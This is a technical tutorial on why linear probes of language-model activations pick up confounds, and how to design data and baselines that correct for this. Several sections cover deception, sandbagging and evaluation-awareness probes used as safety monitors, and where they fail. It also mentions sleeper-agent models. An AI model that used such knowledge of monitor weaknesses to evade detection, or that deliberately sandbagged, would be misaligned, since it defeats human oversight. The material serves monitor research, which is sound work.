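The proof starts from the concept-only probe and turns it slightly towards the confound, keeping the length of w the same. In the example above, a turn of 5 degrees reduces the concept's contribution to the score of (1, 3) from 1 to 0.996, because the cosine of a small angle is almost 1. The confound adds 3 × 0.087 = 0.26, so the margin rises to about 1.26. A smaller confound adds less, but the gain still exceeds the loss for a small enough turn, since the gain is proportional to the angle and the loss to its square. Examples further from the boundary may move closer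 to it, but a small enough turn keeps them outside the margin. The concept-only probe therefore never had the largest possible margin. Kumar and colleagues also proved the converse for a concept with a single coordinate: if the confound does not separate the nearest examples, the probe with the largest margin gives it no weight.

Because the maximum-margin direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, it can give a confound positive weight even when the confound is lower on average in the positive class. Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0.5) and (5, −3), and the negative ones are (−1, −0.5) and (−5, 3), where the second coordinate is the confound. The difference of means, another standard method, gives the direction (6, −2.5), in which the confound has negative weight. The maximum-margin direction is (0.8, 0.4), in which the confound has positive weight, because it is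 higher in the positive example of the pair nearest the boundary.

By the lemma, this weight is not zero, but how much harm it does depends on its size. If the two original training examples were (1, k) and (−1, −k), the score of a new example at (1, −k) would have the same sign as 1 − k². With k = 3 the probe gets that example wrong, but with k = 0.1 it gets it right, even though it gives the confound some weight. The separate coordinates are an idealisation that Kumar and colleagues chose to make the concept as easy as possible to isolate. They then proved that deleting a direction found this way can also damage the correlated property.

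### Counterexamples and spare dimensions

Adding (1, −3) to the training set as a positive example and (−1, 3) as a negative one fixes the misclassification. Now w₁ + 3w₂ and w₁ − 3w₂ must both be at least 1. Adding the two conditions shows that w₁ is at least 1, so the shortest vector that satisfies them is (1, 0), which gives the confound no weight.

A maximum-margin probe needs only one such pair, even among a thousand ordinary pairs, because it must classify every example correctly. A difference-of-means probe weights counterexamples by their share of the data. If they make up a share q of each class, its direction is (1, 3(1 − 2q)). When q is 0.1, the direction is (1, 2.4), and a new example at (1, −3) scores −6.2, which puts it in the wrong class. The probe classifies that example correctly only if q is greater than 4/9.

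Maximising the margin makes much better use of rare counterexamples in two dimensions, but this advantage can disappear in thousands of dimensions. Suppose that activations have a third coordinate unrelated to either property. It is 0 for the two ordinary examples but happens to be 6 for the positive counterexample and −6 for the negative one. The positive training examples are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 6), and the negative ones are (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, 3, −6).

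The direction (1, 0, 0) still separates the examples, with a margin of 1. But the maximum-margin direction is (2/11, 3/11, 3/11), with a margin of 2.35. It scores (1, 3, 0) at 2/11 + 9/11 = 1 and (1, −3, 6) at 2/11 − 9/11 + 18/11 = 1, so it classifies all four examples correctly. A new counterexample won't share the accidental value in the third coordinate. If it is at (1, −3, 0), it scores −7/11, or about −0.64, and the probe misclassifies it. The spare dimension has let the probe memorise the original counterexamples while still relying on the confound.

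Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in general in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In their setting, each example has a noisy measurement of the concept, a cleaner measurement of the confound and many dimensions of pure noise. A probe that relies on the confound has to memorise only the exceptions, while one that relies on the concept has to memorise every example whose noisy measurement is misleading, a fixed fraction of the training set. Memorising an example makes w longer, so if exceptions are rare enough, the shortest w that fits every example relies on the confound.

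Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which at most about one training example in 2,000 is an exception. With enough noise dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples in some group (a combination of label and confound). If there are no noise dimensions and each group has equal total weight in training, the error in the worst group can stay below a quarter.

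One of their experiments closely resembles probing. They passed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of them against a matching background, through a fixed network and turned its output into a varying number of random features. They then fitted logistic regression to those features, giving equal weight to each group, meaning each combination of bird type and background. With 90 features, the probe misclassified 17.7 per cent of the worst group in the training set and 26.6 per cent in the test set. Probes with enough features to fit every training example misclassified at least 42.4 per cent of the worst test group. Their average error was lower, so overall accuracy alone would have made them look better.

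Giving the exceptions more weight does not help a probe that can fit every example. The maximum-margin conditions require each example to be far enough on the correct side, and counting an example twice only repeats a condition. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding ordinary examples until all the groups were the same size, which left 4.6 per cent of the bird photographs. Adding features then reduced the error in the worst group. Discarding examples also helped with a neural network for classifying hair colour. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best network trained on all the data with extra weight for rare groups.

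### Weights that cancel noise

A probe can also give weight to a coordinate that has no relation to the label at all. Researchers who record brain activity met this problem long before anyone probed language models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

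x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves exactly the signal s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second weight is as large as the first, although the second channel contains none of the signal. Someone who used the weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it is in both channels.

In a second example, the two classes have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel, which doesn't separate the classes on its own, twice the weight of the first. Its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, so the large second weight improves the classification.

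Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the list of weights that best extracts the signal from the data. The pattern shows how strongly each channel changes when the signal changes. For a single probe, they proved that multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern, up to its length. The covariance matrix lists the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose s is 1 or −1 equally often and d is independent of it with a variance of 4. Then x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The multiplication gives

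first entry: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
second entry: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The result is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in the first channel only.

They also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The correlation between the weights of ordinary classifiers and the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. The uncorrected weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next, since they depend on the noise as well as the signal.

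For a probe fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and the label. With two classes, this has the same direction as the difference of means, so the difference of means estimates the pattern rather than the probe's weights. In the heartbeat example it gives (2, 0), the direction of the signal. It is a worse classifier than the fitted probe because it cannot subtract the disturbance. If d follows a bell curve, the difference of means classifies about 69 per cent of examples correctly, while the weights (1, −1) classify all of them correctly. Marks and Tegmark warned that logistic regression can move away from a concept's own direction as its accuracy improves, and this is one way that can happen.

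The choice between the filter and the pattern depends on the purpose. In Haufe and colleagues' examples, a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs an accurate reading, while a surgeon needs to know where a brain function is located. A monitor for harmful requests also needs an accurate reading, so it can use the filter. Someone who wants to know how the activations change when the concept is present needs the pattern.

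The correction does not remove a confound. For the training examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the variances are 1 and 9 and the covariance is 3. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (0.1, 0.3) gives the pattern (1, 3). The pattern still includes the confound because the confound changes with the label in this data. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain processes that occur together, which none of these methods can distinguish.

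### Predicting activations from properties

If several properties correlate with the label, another approach is to reverse the prediction. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from a list of known properties. The paper addresses cases such as grammatical category, where many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so a probe for nouns might only be detecting particular words.

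An encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the numbers in an activation from several sets of properties. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to predict. To find what one set contributes beyond all the others, the researcher removes it, refits the regression and measures how much the error rises.

Suppose we fit an encoding probe to activations at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the confound. The two properties together explain all the variance. Removing the concept leaves 10 per cent unexplained, and removing the confound leaves 90 per cent. If the data contains only (1, 3) and (−1, −3), removing either property makes no difference, because the other predicts the activations equally well, but removing both leaves all the variance unexplained.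 These results don't identify which property is responsible, but they show that the data cannot distinguish the two. An ordinary probe would reach 100 per cent accuracy on the same two points, and that score would not show the problem.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an older language model, and to versions of the speech model wav2vec2. They represented grammar by features such as part of speech and position in the sentence, and words by lists of numbers that ignore context. Removing the word features raised the error more than removing the grammatical ones, but removing only the grammatical features still raised it in every model. So the models held grammatical information beyond what came from recognising words, at least as far as the word features captured them.

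The speech results show that accuracy and contribution can differ widely. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. But in the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker at every layer. In a version the researchers trained to identify speakers, speech sounds contributed almost nothing in the top layers, though an ordinary probe could still recognise them there better than chance.

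An encoding probe can only account for the properties on its list, so the researcher still has to think of the confound. The size of each contribution also depends on how the researcher describes the property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word features from 100 numbers per word to 25, the features' contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its former size. They therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties within one model. A property that makes a small contribution can still be useful for detection. In the four-point example, the concept accounts for only a tenth of the variance but can be decoded perfectly.

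### What regularisation, averaging and fewer dimensions can correct

Researchers commonly constrain a probe by penalising long weight vectors, using the difference of means, or reducing the number of dimensions before fitting. None of these methods helps when the confound agrees with the label in every training example. If the only examples are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), a penalty shortens w but doesn't change its direction, the difference of means points in that same direction, and reducing the dimensions keeps it because the data varies along no other. The methods differ in how they affect the other faults.

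Regularisation usually means adding λ/2 times the squared length of w to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty removes any weight in dimensions where the training examples do not differ, because that weight makes w longer without improving the fit. If λ is tiny and the classes are separable, logistic regression still ends up close to the maximum-margin direction. If λ is very large, w stays near zero and every example gets almost the same predicted probability. The examples in each class then have nearly equal influence on w, and its direction approaches the difference of means. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, proved a similar connection for the support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier that can tolerate some errors. They found that in many cases it amounts to a "cropped"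 version of the difference of means.

A strong penalty therefore makes rare counterexamples harder to memorise, but it also reduces their influence to their share of the data, which may be too little to turn the probe away from the confound. Giving each group equal weight solves the second problem, so reweighting helps when combined with a strong penalty, even though it does nothing on its own for a probe that fits every example. In the example with the spare third coordinate, the groups are already the same size. The difference of means there is (2, 0, 6), which gives the new counterexample (1, −3, 0) a score of 2 and so classifies it correctly, whereas the maximum-margin probe got it wrong. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that stronger regularisation, combined with equal weight for each group, reduced the worst-group error of large models, though it somewhat increased their average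 error.

Noise cancelling also fades as the penalty grows. In the heartbeat example, we can fit a least-squares probe that adds λ times the squared length of w to the average squared error. The weights are in the proportion 1 to −1 without a penalty, 1 to −0.8 with λ = 1 and 1 to −0.29 with λ = 10, and they approach the pattern, (1, 0), as λ grows further. But accuracy falls from 100 per cent without a penalty to 99.4 per cent with λ = 1 and 76 per cent with λ = 10. People usually tune λ for accuracy, so they will choose a small value and get weights that are still far from the pattern. In the simulations with 64 channels, tuned penalties raised the correlation between weights and pattern from 0.44 to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the type of penalty. Haufe and colleagues concluded that regularisation does not make weights interpretable, though it can make the extracted signal more accurate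 when data is scarce.

The difference of means avoids noise cancelling because it ignores how coordinates vary together. Despite its simplicity, it can still fit noise. Suppose 600 activations were pure noise, independent and with the same variance in all 5,120 dimensions, and were labelled by coin flips. Each example contributes to the average of its own class, and in so many dimensions that small contribution is usually enough to put its score on the correct side of the threshold. The difference of means would classify more than 99 per cent of the training examples correctly but only about half of any new ones, so it needs held-out data as much as logistic regression does.

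Reducing the number of dimensions directly limits memorisation. With 50 dimensions instead of 5,120, half of all random labellings are separable at 102 examples, and almost none are at 600. A perfect fit to 600 examples would then be unlikely to occur by chance, and the probe would have few spare dimensions for fitting counterexamples.

Researchers usually choose the dimensions by keeping the principal components with the greatest variance, though they can also select components by how well they transfer to other data. Variance is a poor guide to relevance. In the heartbeat example, the component with the greatest variance mixes the signal with a larger amount of the disturbance, and a probe restricted to it would be right about 60 per cent of the time. The result is worse with activations at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the confound has nine times the variance of the concept.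 Keeping only one component would then discard the concept, and no probe fitted afterwards could recover it.

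## Building the training data: which property the probe follows when two coincide

One of the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used to compare probes contains texts by people and texts by ChatGPT. Logistic regression on the activation at the last token separated the two with an AUROC of 0.975. But the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A probe could therefore get many of the labels right from the last token alone.

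The researchers noticed this while looking at individual latents of a sparse autoencoder. One latent separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, so they counted the final tokens. They then showed that a plain probe would have led to the same discovery. When they ran the trained logistic regression over about 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark.

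This check needs no new labels, but it works best for confounds that show up in single tokens. A probe that responds to the length of a text would be harder to catch this way. Length was a confound elsewhere in the same collection, where one latent that perfectly separated short texts from long ones also scored about 0.99 on three datasets meant to test the category of a news article.

### Contests between two properties

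The earlier example of Spanish code and English prose comes from a larger experiment that tested which property a classifier follows when two coincide. The researcher defined 37 properties of a text, each with two values. Some concerned style, such as formal or casual wording. Others concerned content, such as whether a text makes a false claim, gives harmful advice or shows sycophancy by going along with a user's mistake. A few were mechanical, such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

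Two properties, such as language and whether the text is code, give four combinations: Spanish code, Spanish prose, English code and English prose. The researcher trained a classifier to separate two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, so that either property alone predicted every label, and then tested it on the other two. A classifier that groups Spanish prose with Spanish code is following language, and one that groups it with English prose is following whether the text is code.

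The 37 properties make 666 pairs, and 663 of them allowed all four combinations. A probe could also be trained on each pair the other way round, for example with Spanish prose against English code, which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that they had the intended properties. Topics for both classes came from the same pool. The main probe used activations from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged over all the tokens of a passage. For comparison, the researcher also fine-tuned the whole model on the same labels.

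The margin of a contest was the average score in favour of one property on the two test combinations. The researcher gave each property a single number, its strength, chosen so that the difference between two strengths was as close as possible to the margin between those properties. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the predicted margin would be 5 in favour of language. To test this method, the researcher left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. The researcher predicted the winner correctly in 96.5 per cent of cases for probes and 92.4 per cent for fine-tuned models.

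For probes, a property's strength closely tracked how far it moved the average activation. A short calculation explains why. Let u be the change in the average activation from prose to code, v the change from English to Spanish, and m the average of all four combinations. If the two changes simply add up, Spanish code lies at m + ½u + ½v and English prose at m − ½u − ½v, so the difference of means is u + v. Spanish prose lies at m − ½u + ½v. With the threshold halfway between the two training classes, its score is

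(−½u + ½v)·(u + v) = ½(|v|² − |u|²)

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. If |v| is 3 and |u| is 2, Spanish prose scores 2.5, and the probe puts it in the same class as Spanish code. English code scores −2.5, and the probe puts it with English prose. The probe sorts by language in both cases, because language moves the activations further.

This result is exact only for the difference of means and approximate for the strongly penalised logistic regression the researcher used. With a weak penalty, the examples nearest the boundary matter more, so average differences may be a poorer guide.

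Language and leetspeak, which affect a passage from beginning to end, were among the strongest properties. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone building a safety monitor. The order was almost the same in four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It varied somewhat by layer, with language losing much of its strength in the middle layers. But lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom throughout, so choosing a different layer would probably not have helped.

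Describing the intended property in the prompt barely changed the probe's scores, even though the description came before the passage and so could affect the activations on it. The same instruction usually shifted the fine-tuned model towards the named property. Exaggerating the weaker property also had little effect on the probe. In one exaggerated passage, every sentence was an absurd lie, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. On average, exaggeration moved the probe's margin by 0.22, compared with margins of 5 to 20 in clear contests, and it changed the winner in only one of 663 contests.

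The researcher thinks the overall picture has about an 80 per cent chance of being right, but that at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong. AI systems wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. The researcher only spot-checked the automatically generated passages and worries most about those. The ranking also did not fully hold in a version with six properties. The contests are an extreme case, since real data usually contains at least a few examples in which the two properties disagree.

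### What each source of examples brings with it

Researchers often take each class from a different existing dataset. Any difference between the two datasets besides the concept then becomes part of the difference of means. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline to answer, points out that earlier work on refusal drew its classes from separate datasets in this way.

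One example is a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained it in the usual way, with questions from three standard benchmarks as examples of evaluation and real users' chat requests as examples of deployment. The probe classified nearly all of both correctly. When a language model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as evaluation. When the requests were rewritten in an academic tone but kept their free form, it classified almost none as evaluation. So the probe had mostly learned the layout of a benchmark question and was little affected by formal language.

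Instructing a model to play a role avoids differences between datasets but makes the instruction a confound. Natarajan and colleagues trained a generic deception probe to distinguish an honest role from a deceptive one on identical statements. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on the statement's truth. This left only the effect of the instruction, which may include much more than an intention to deceive. The probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the same answer correctly.

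More examples of instructed lying do not solve this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes small neural networks, rather than linear probes, trained on the activations of four language models. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, they had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds. Adding training examples slightly lowered the average on the other kinds. One of these was a model under pressure choosing a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, where the AUROC was 0.49 for one model and 0.47 for another, no better than guessing. For Llama-3.3-70B, performance dropped least on a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie, which is consistent with the networks partly detecting the instruction.

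Luikham (2026) tested both directions of transfer with logistic regression in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive, which determined the label. In the spontaneous set, every scenario contained an incentive to deceive but no such instruction, and another language model judged whether each answer was deceptive.

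Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out spontaneous examples and 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had a perfect AUROC on instructed examples but only 0.918 on spontaneous ones, even with the best choice of token positions. The difference was much larger when the probes had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed examples correctly identified 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions. Those trained on spontaneous examples identified all the instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of the instructed omissions.

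One likely reason is that a probe can classify every example in the instructed set by detecting the effect of the instruction. In the spontaneous set, the prompt contains an incentive whether or not the model deceives. A probe trained and tested on the last token of these prompts had an AUROC of only 0.604, so the prompt alone was a weak predictor of deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, and that its noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of the setting. The experiment covers one model and artificial scenarios written by another model. Spontaneous examples are also harder to collect. Without an instruction, the model rarely fabricated answers, so Luikham had few such cases.

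When a model rarely shows a behaviour, researchers may use text from another model as examples of it. Suppose a developer wants to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, but the monitored model never does it. If another model writes the sandbagging examples and the monitored model writes the normal ones, the probe may learn to tell the two writers apart. Using the same writer for both classes removes this confound. Natarajan and colleagues' training data avoids it because the same ready-made statements appear in both classes. But they then applied the probe to answers that the monitored model wrote itself, and the training data contained no text of that kind.

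Even when a single writer produces all the examples, its choice of words can reveal the labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used GPT-4o to write two kinds of request, those where a mistake could cause serious harm and those where it could not. At first, GPT-4o relied heavily on particular words to convey the stakes. The researchers therefore had it describe pairs of situations with the same domain and kinds of people, then write a request for each, keeping the two as similar as possible. They also removed ambiguous requests and those with the most obvious giveaway words.

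A classifier that only counted words was 88.9 per cent accurate on their training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" were among the best signs of high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" of low stakes. Their best probe did much better than a word-based classifier on conversations from other sources, so it had learned more than these words.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which two copies of the same model receive a definition of the concept. One copy writes examples with the concept and the other writes examples without it. The setting changes every five examples to add variety, and a separate check removes pairs with wrong labels.

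### Filling all four combinations

The most direct way to remove a known confound is to collect equal numbers of examples for every combination of concept and confound. In the calculation above, the average of the two kinds of code would then be m + ½u, and the average of the two kinds of prose would be m − ½u. The difference of means would be u, with no contribution from language.

Devbunova trained two probes for evaluation awareness. The first was trained on only two combinations of purpose and format, benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. The second was also trained on conversational test items and chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as evaluation.

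| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The second probe no longer relied on the layout, but it may not have learned to recognise evaluation. Both kinds of evaluation prompt came from academic datasets and both kinds of deployment prompt came from the same collection of chats, so the source still coincided with the label. The conversational test items were the opening lines of benchmark dialogues and were shorter than the other prompts. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as deployment. People wrote those prompts to test models, although the prompts look much like user requests.

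Combinations are often missing because they are rare or unnatural, and creating them takes work. Devbunova could rewrite only the chat requests that suited a benchmark format, and the rewriting introduced a new confound because some of the new prompts accidentally included an answer. The first probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards, so the answers had hidden part of the probe's reliance on format.

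Filling only three of the four combinations takes less work, and it sometimes succeeds. In the experiment with 37 properties, the researcher added one of the missing combinations to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker property. The classifier classified the fourth combination correctly in 69 per cent of cases. It usually failed when the competing property was much stronger, and most of the failures involved safety-related properties such as lying. Adding a few examples from both missing combinations also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

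The number of combinations doubles with each added confound, from four with one confound to 2,048 with ten. A simpler option is to make each confound equally common in both classes without filling every combination. If the properties' effects on the activations are additive, each confound then cancels out of the difference of means.

Combinations of properties can still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so no single word predicts the label. But a classifier could memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would require each phrase to appear equally often with both labels, so the phrases would no longer predict the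 label and the classifier could learn nothing from them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky were writing about models trained on whole datasets, but anyone building a probe also has to decide which differences between the classes to keep before balancing the rest. Some of the words that predict the label belong to the concept. Requests about serious danger mention emergencies more often, for example, and a dataset without that difference would give a rather odd picture of high-stakes requests.

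Discarding examples from the overrepresented combinations, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the bird photographs, also balances a dataset but leaves less data. *When More is Less* (2023) reports tests on data merged from two hospitals, where a record's hospital could predict its disease label. Making the disease equally common in both hospitals' data often, but not always, improved results for the worst-served group. The benefit was more consistent when the datasets being compared were the same size.

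Balancing the probe's training data changes what the probe learns, but the confound stays in the activations. It can stay there even when researchers train the language model itself on balanced data. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that word overlap between two sentences remained at least as easy to decode after such training, because the model still used it in combination with other information. A later probe trained on unbalanced data could therefore learn the same confound.

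### Matching texts and writing minimal pairs

For properties with many values, such as length and topic, researchers usually match the two classes instead of listing combinations. In Devbunova's study, the median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chat requests. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of chat requests from each band. This left 1,076 examples per class with similar lengths, but excluded chat requests that did not fit. For topics, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same subject, so that the subject's keywords cannot reveal the label.

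The end of each text needs particular care if the probe uses the last token. Removing final spaces and punctuation, or adding the same closing phrase to every text, would have prevented the simplest form of the full-stop problem. However, adding a closing phrase would train the probe on an ending that ordinary texts do not have.

Minimal pairs are the strictest form of matching, because the two texts in a pair are identical except for the part that carries the concept. If the shared part adds the same vector to both activations, subtracting one activation from the other removes that vector. The difference of means is the average of these differences, so it then contains only what the change contributes.

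*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives a recipe with 25 such pairs. For a probe of gender, only the word that marks gender changes within a pair, while the sentence structure and profession vary between pairs. Without that variety, the direction might depend on how the concept appears in one kind of sentence. Language models can do much of the writing. For *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, a language model blanked out the part of a question that prompts abstention and filled the gap with a phrase that has the opposite effect. To make a clear question ambiguous, for example, it could replace a name with one that has several meanings.

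But anything that changes along with the concept is still a confound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents a task as a user's request for help and the other as an evaluation, for instance by mentioning a benchmark or test. Matching rules out many unrelated features, and the researchers think the probe is unlikely to capture any, but a probe that responded to words such as "test" would fit these pairs equally well. A useful check would be a prompt in which a student asks for help with a school test, since it contains the word but isn't an evaluation.

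Many concepts cannot be isolated by changing one word. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) stresses how hard it is to write texts that differ in a single concept, and its evaluation relies on 27 existing sets of word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts". Whether a request involves high stakes, for example, depends on the whole situation. In the matched examples for the high-stakes probe, one request concerned a chemical plant illegally discharging waste and the other a school composting project. Both came from people anxiously asking for help with an environmental problem, but they differed in much more than the stakes. Short artificial pairs also give little evidence of how the concept appears in long, untidy conversations.

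Adding real examples from the setting where the probe will be used can correct some of this. In the high-stakes study, as few as 32 labelled real examples clearly improved probes trained on synthetic data, and the synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. Adding real examples requires cases of both classes, which are hard to find for rare behaviour, and those cases can have confounds of their own.

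To deliberately balance a confound across the four combinations, a researcher has to name it and know which value each text has. Matching texts on length, for example, will not balance their final punctuation. Minimal pairs offer some protection against unnamed confounds because they cancel anything the two texts have in common, but they cannot cancel an unnoticed change that always accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues could easily have given every text the same ending, but they had no reason to until a latent led them to notice the full stops.

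## Checking the probe against simple baselines

A probe can score well on held-out examples for reasons that have little to do with the intended concept. The score may be luck, the probe may have memorised which label goes with which word, or the wording of the texts may reveal the labels. Researchers check for these causes by repeating the procedure with one part replaced and comparing the scores. The oldest of these baselines test only for luck and memorising, so a probe that relies on a confound such as wording passes them easily.

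### Shuffled labels and random directions

To find out what luck alone can achieve, a researcher keeps the activations, shuffles the labels among the examples, and fits and tests a new probe. Many shuffles give the range of scores to expect when the labels have nothing to do with the activations. If b out of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

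Training the probe on shuffled labels many times estimates how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a baseline of ten shuffles. Ten are enough to check that shuffled labels give scores near chance, but the smallest p-value they allow is 1/11, or about 0.09.

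The researcher has to repeat the whole procedure for every shuffle, including any choice that depended on the scores, such as picking the best of 40 layers. If the predictions at 40 layers were independent random guesses on 50 test examples, the best layer would typically get about 65 per cent right. Refitting the probe matters too. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) compared two tests on simulated data with no real difference between the classes. A test that refitted the probe to each shuffle gave false positives in 2 to 2.5 per cent of runs. A test that kept one fitted probe and only resampled the examples gave them in up to 8.7 per cent, above the intended limit of 5. Refitting can be fast. If the probe minimises squared error, its held-out scores are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels, so each new shuffle takes a single multiplication.

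Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every confound as well as to the concept, so beating the shuffled labels doesn't show which of these the probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning and compared it with 5,000 shuffles. The p-value was below 0.0002, so luck was not a plausible explanation. But each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, and a probe that only recognised the datasets would have had the same p-value.

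A quicker check replaces the probe's direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the fitted directions reached 0.7 or more. Random directions average 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1 and both versions are equally likely to come up. Only the spread of the scores is therefore informative, and it was narrow in these six models. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A narrow spread shows that the classes do not differ along most directions, but it doesn't identify the property that the fitted direction follows. In the six-model study, the test prompts for one class came from a benchmark and those for the other came from a collection of user chats, so source was again a possible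 confound.

### Untrained models

Some labels are easy to predict from the words alone. Even a model with random weights assigns each word its own list of numbers, so a probe on its activations can learn that "table" is usually a noun. The untrained-model baseline measures how accurately a probe can predict the labels without anything the model learned in training. The researcher resets the model's weights to random values, runs the same texts through it and fits the same kind of probe.

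*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compared probes on trained and untrained versions of the smallest GPT-2 model. Logistic regression identified parts of speech with 89.6 per cent accuracy in the trained model and 38.8 per cent in the untrained one. Always guessing the most common tag would have given 12.6 per cent. So the probe could learn a good deal from random activations, but most of its accuracy depended on what the model had learned. On a task about whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the probe on the trained model was 81.2 per cent accurate, only slightly better than the 78.3 per cent from always giving the most common answer.

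If a probe does much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, word identity and the probe's own training are not enough to explain its accuracy. The probe could still be detecting a confound, because training also makes languages, topics and layouts easier to decode. For example, a probe that detected Spanish instead of code would probably also do much better on the trained model.

### Control tasks

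Shuffled labels cannot show how much a probe memorises about individual words. Each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, so anything the probe memorises is useless on new text, and its held-out score stays at chance. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore gave each word the same random label everywhere it appears, so that a probe could learn the task only by memorising.

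Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a collection of English sentences, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, with common tags drawn more often. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as a verb. Apart from lucky guesses, a probe can get a test word right on the control task only if the word also appeared in training, because it has to identify the word from its activation and recall the arbitrary tag.

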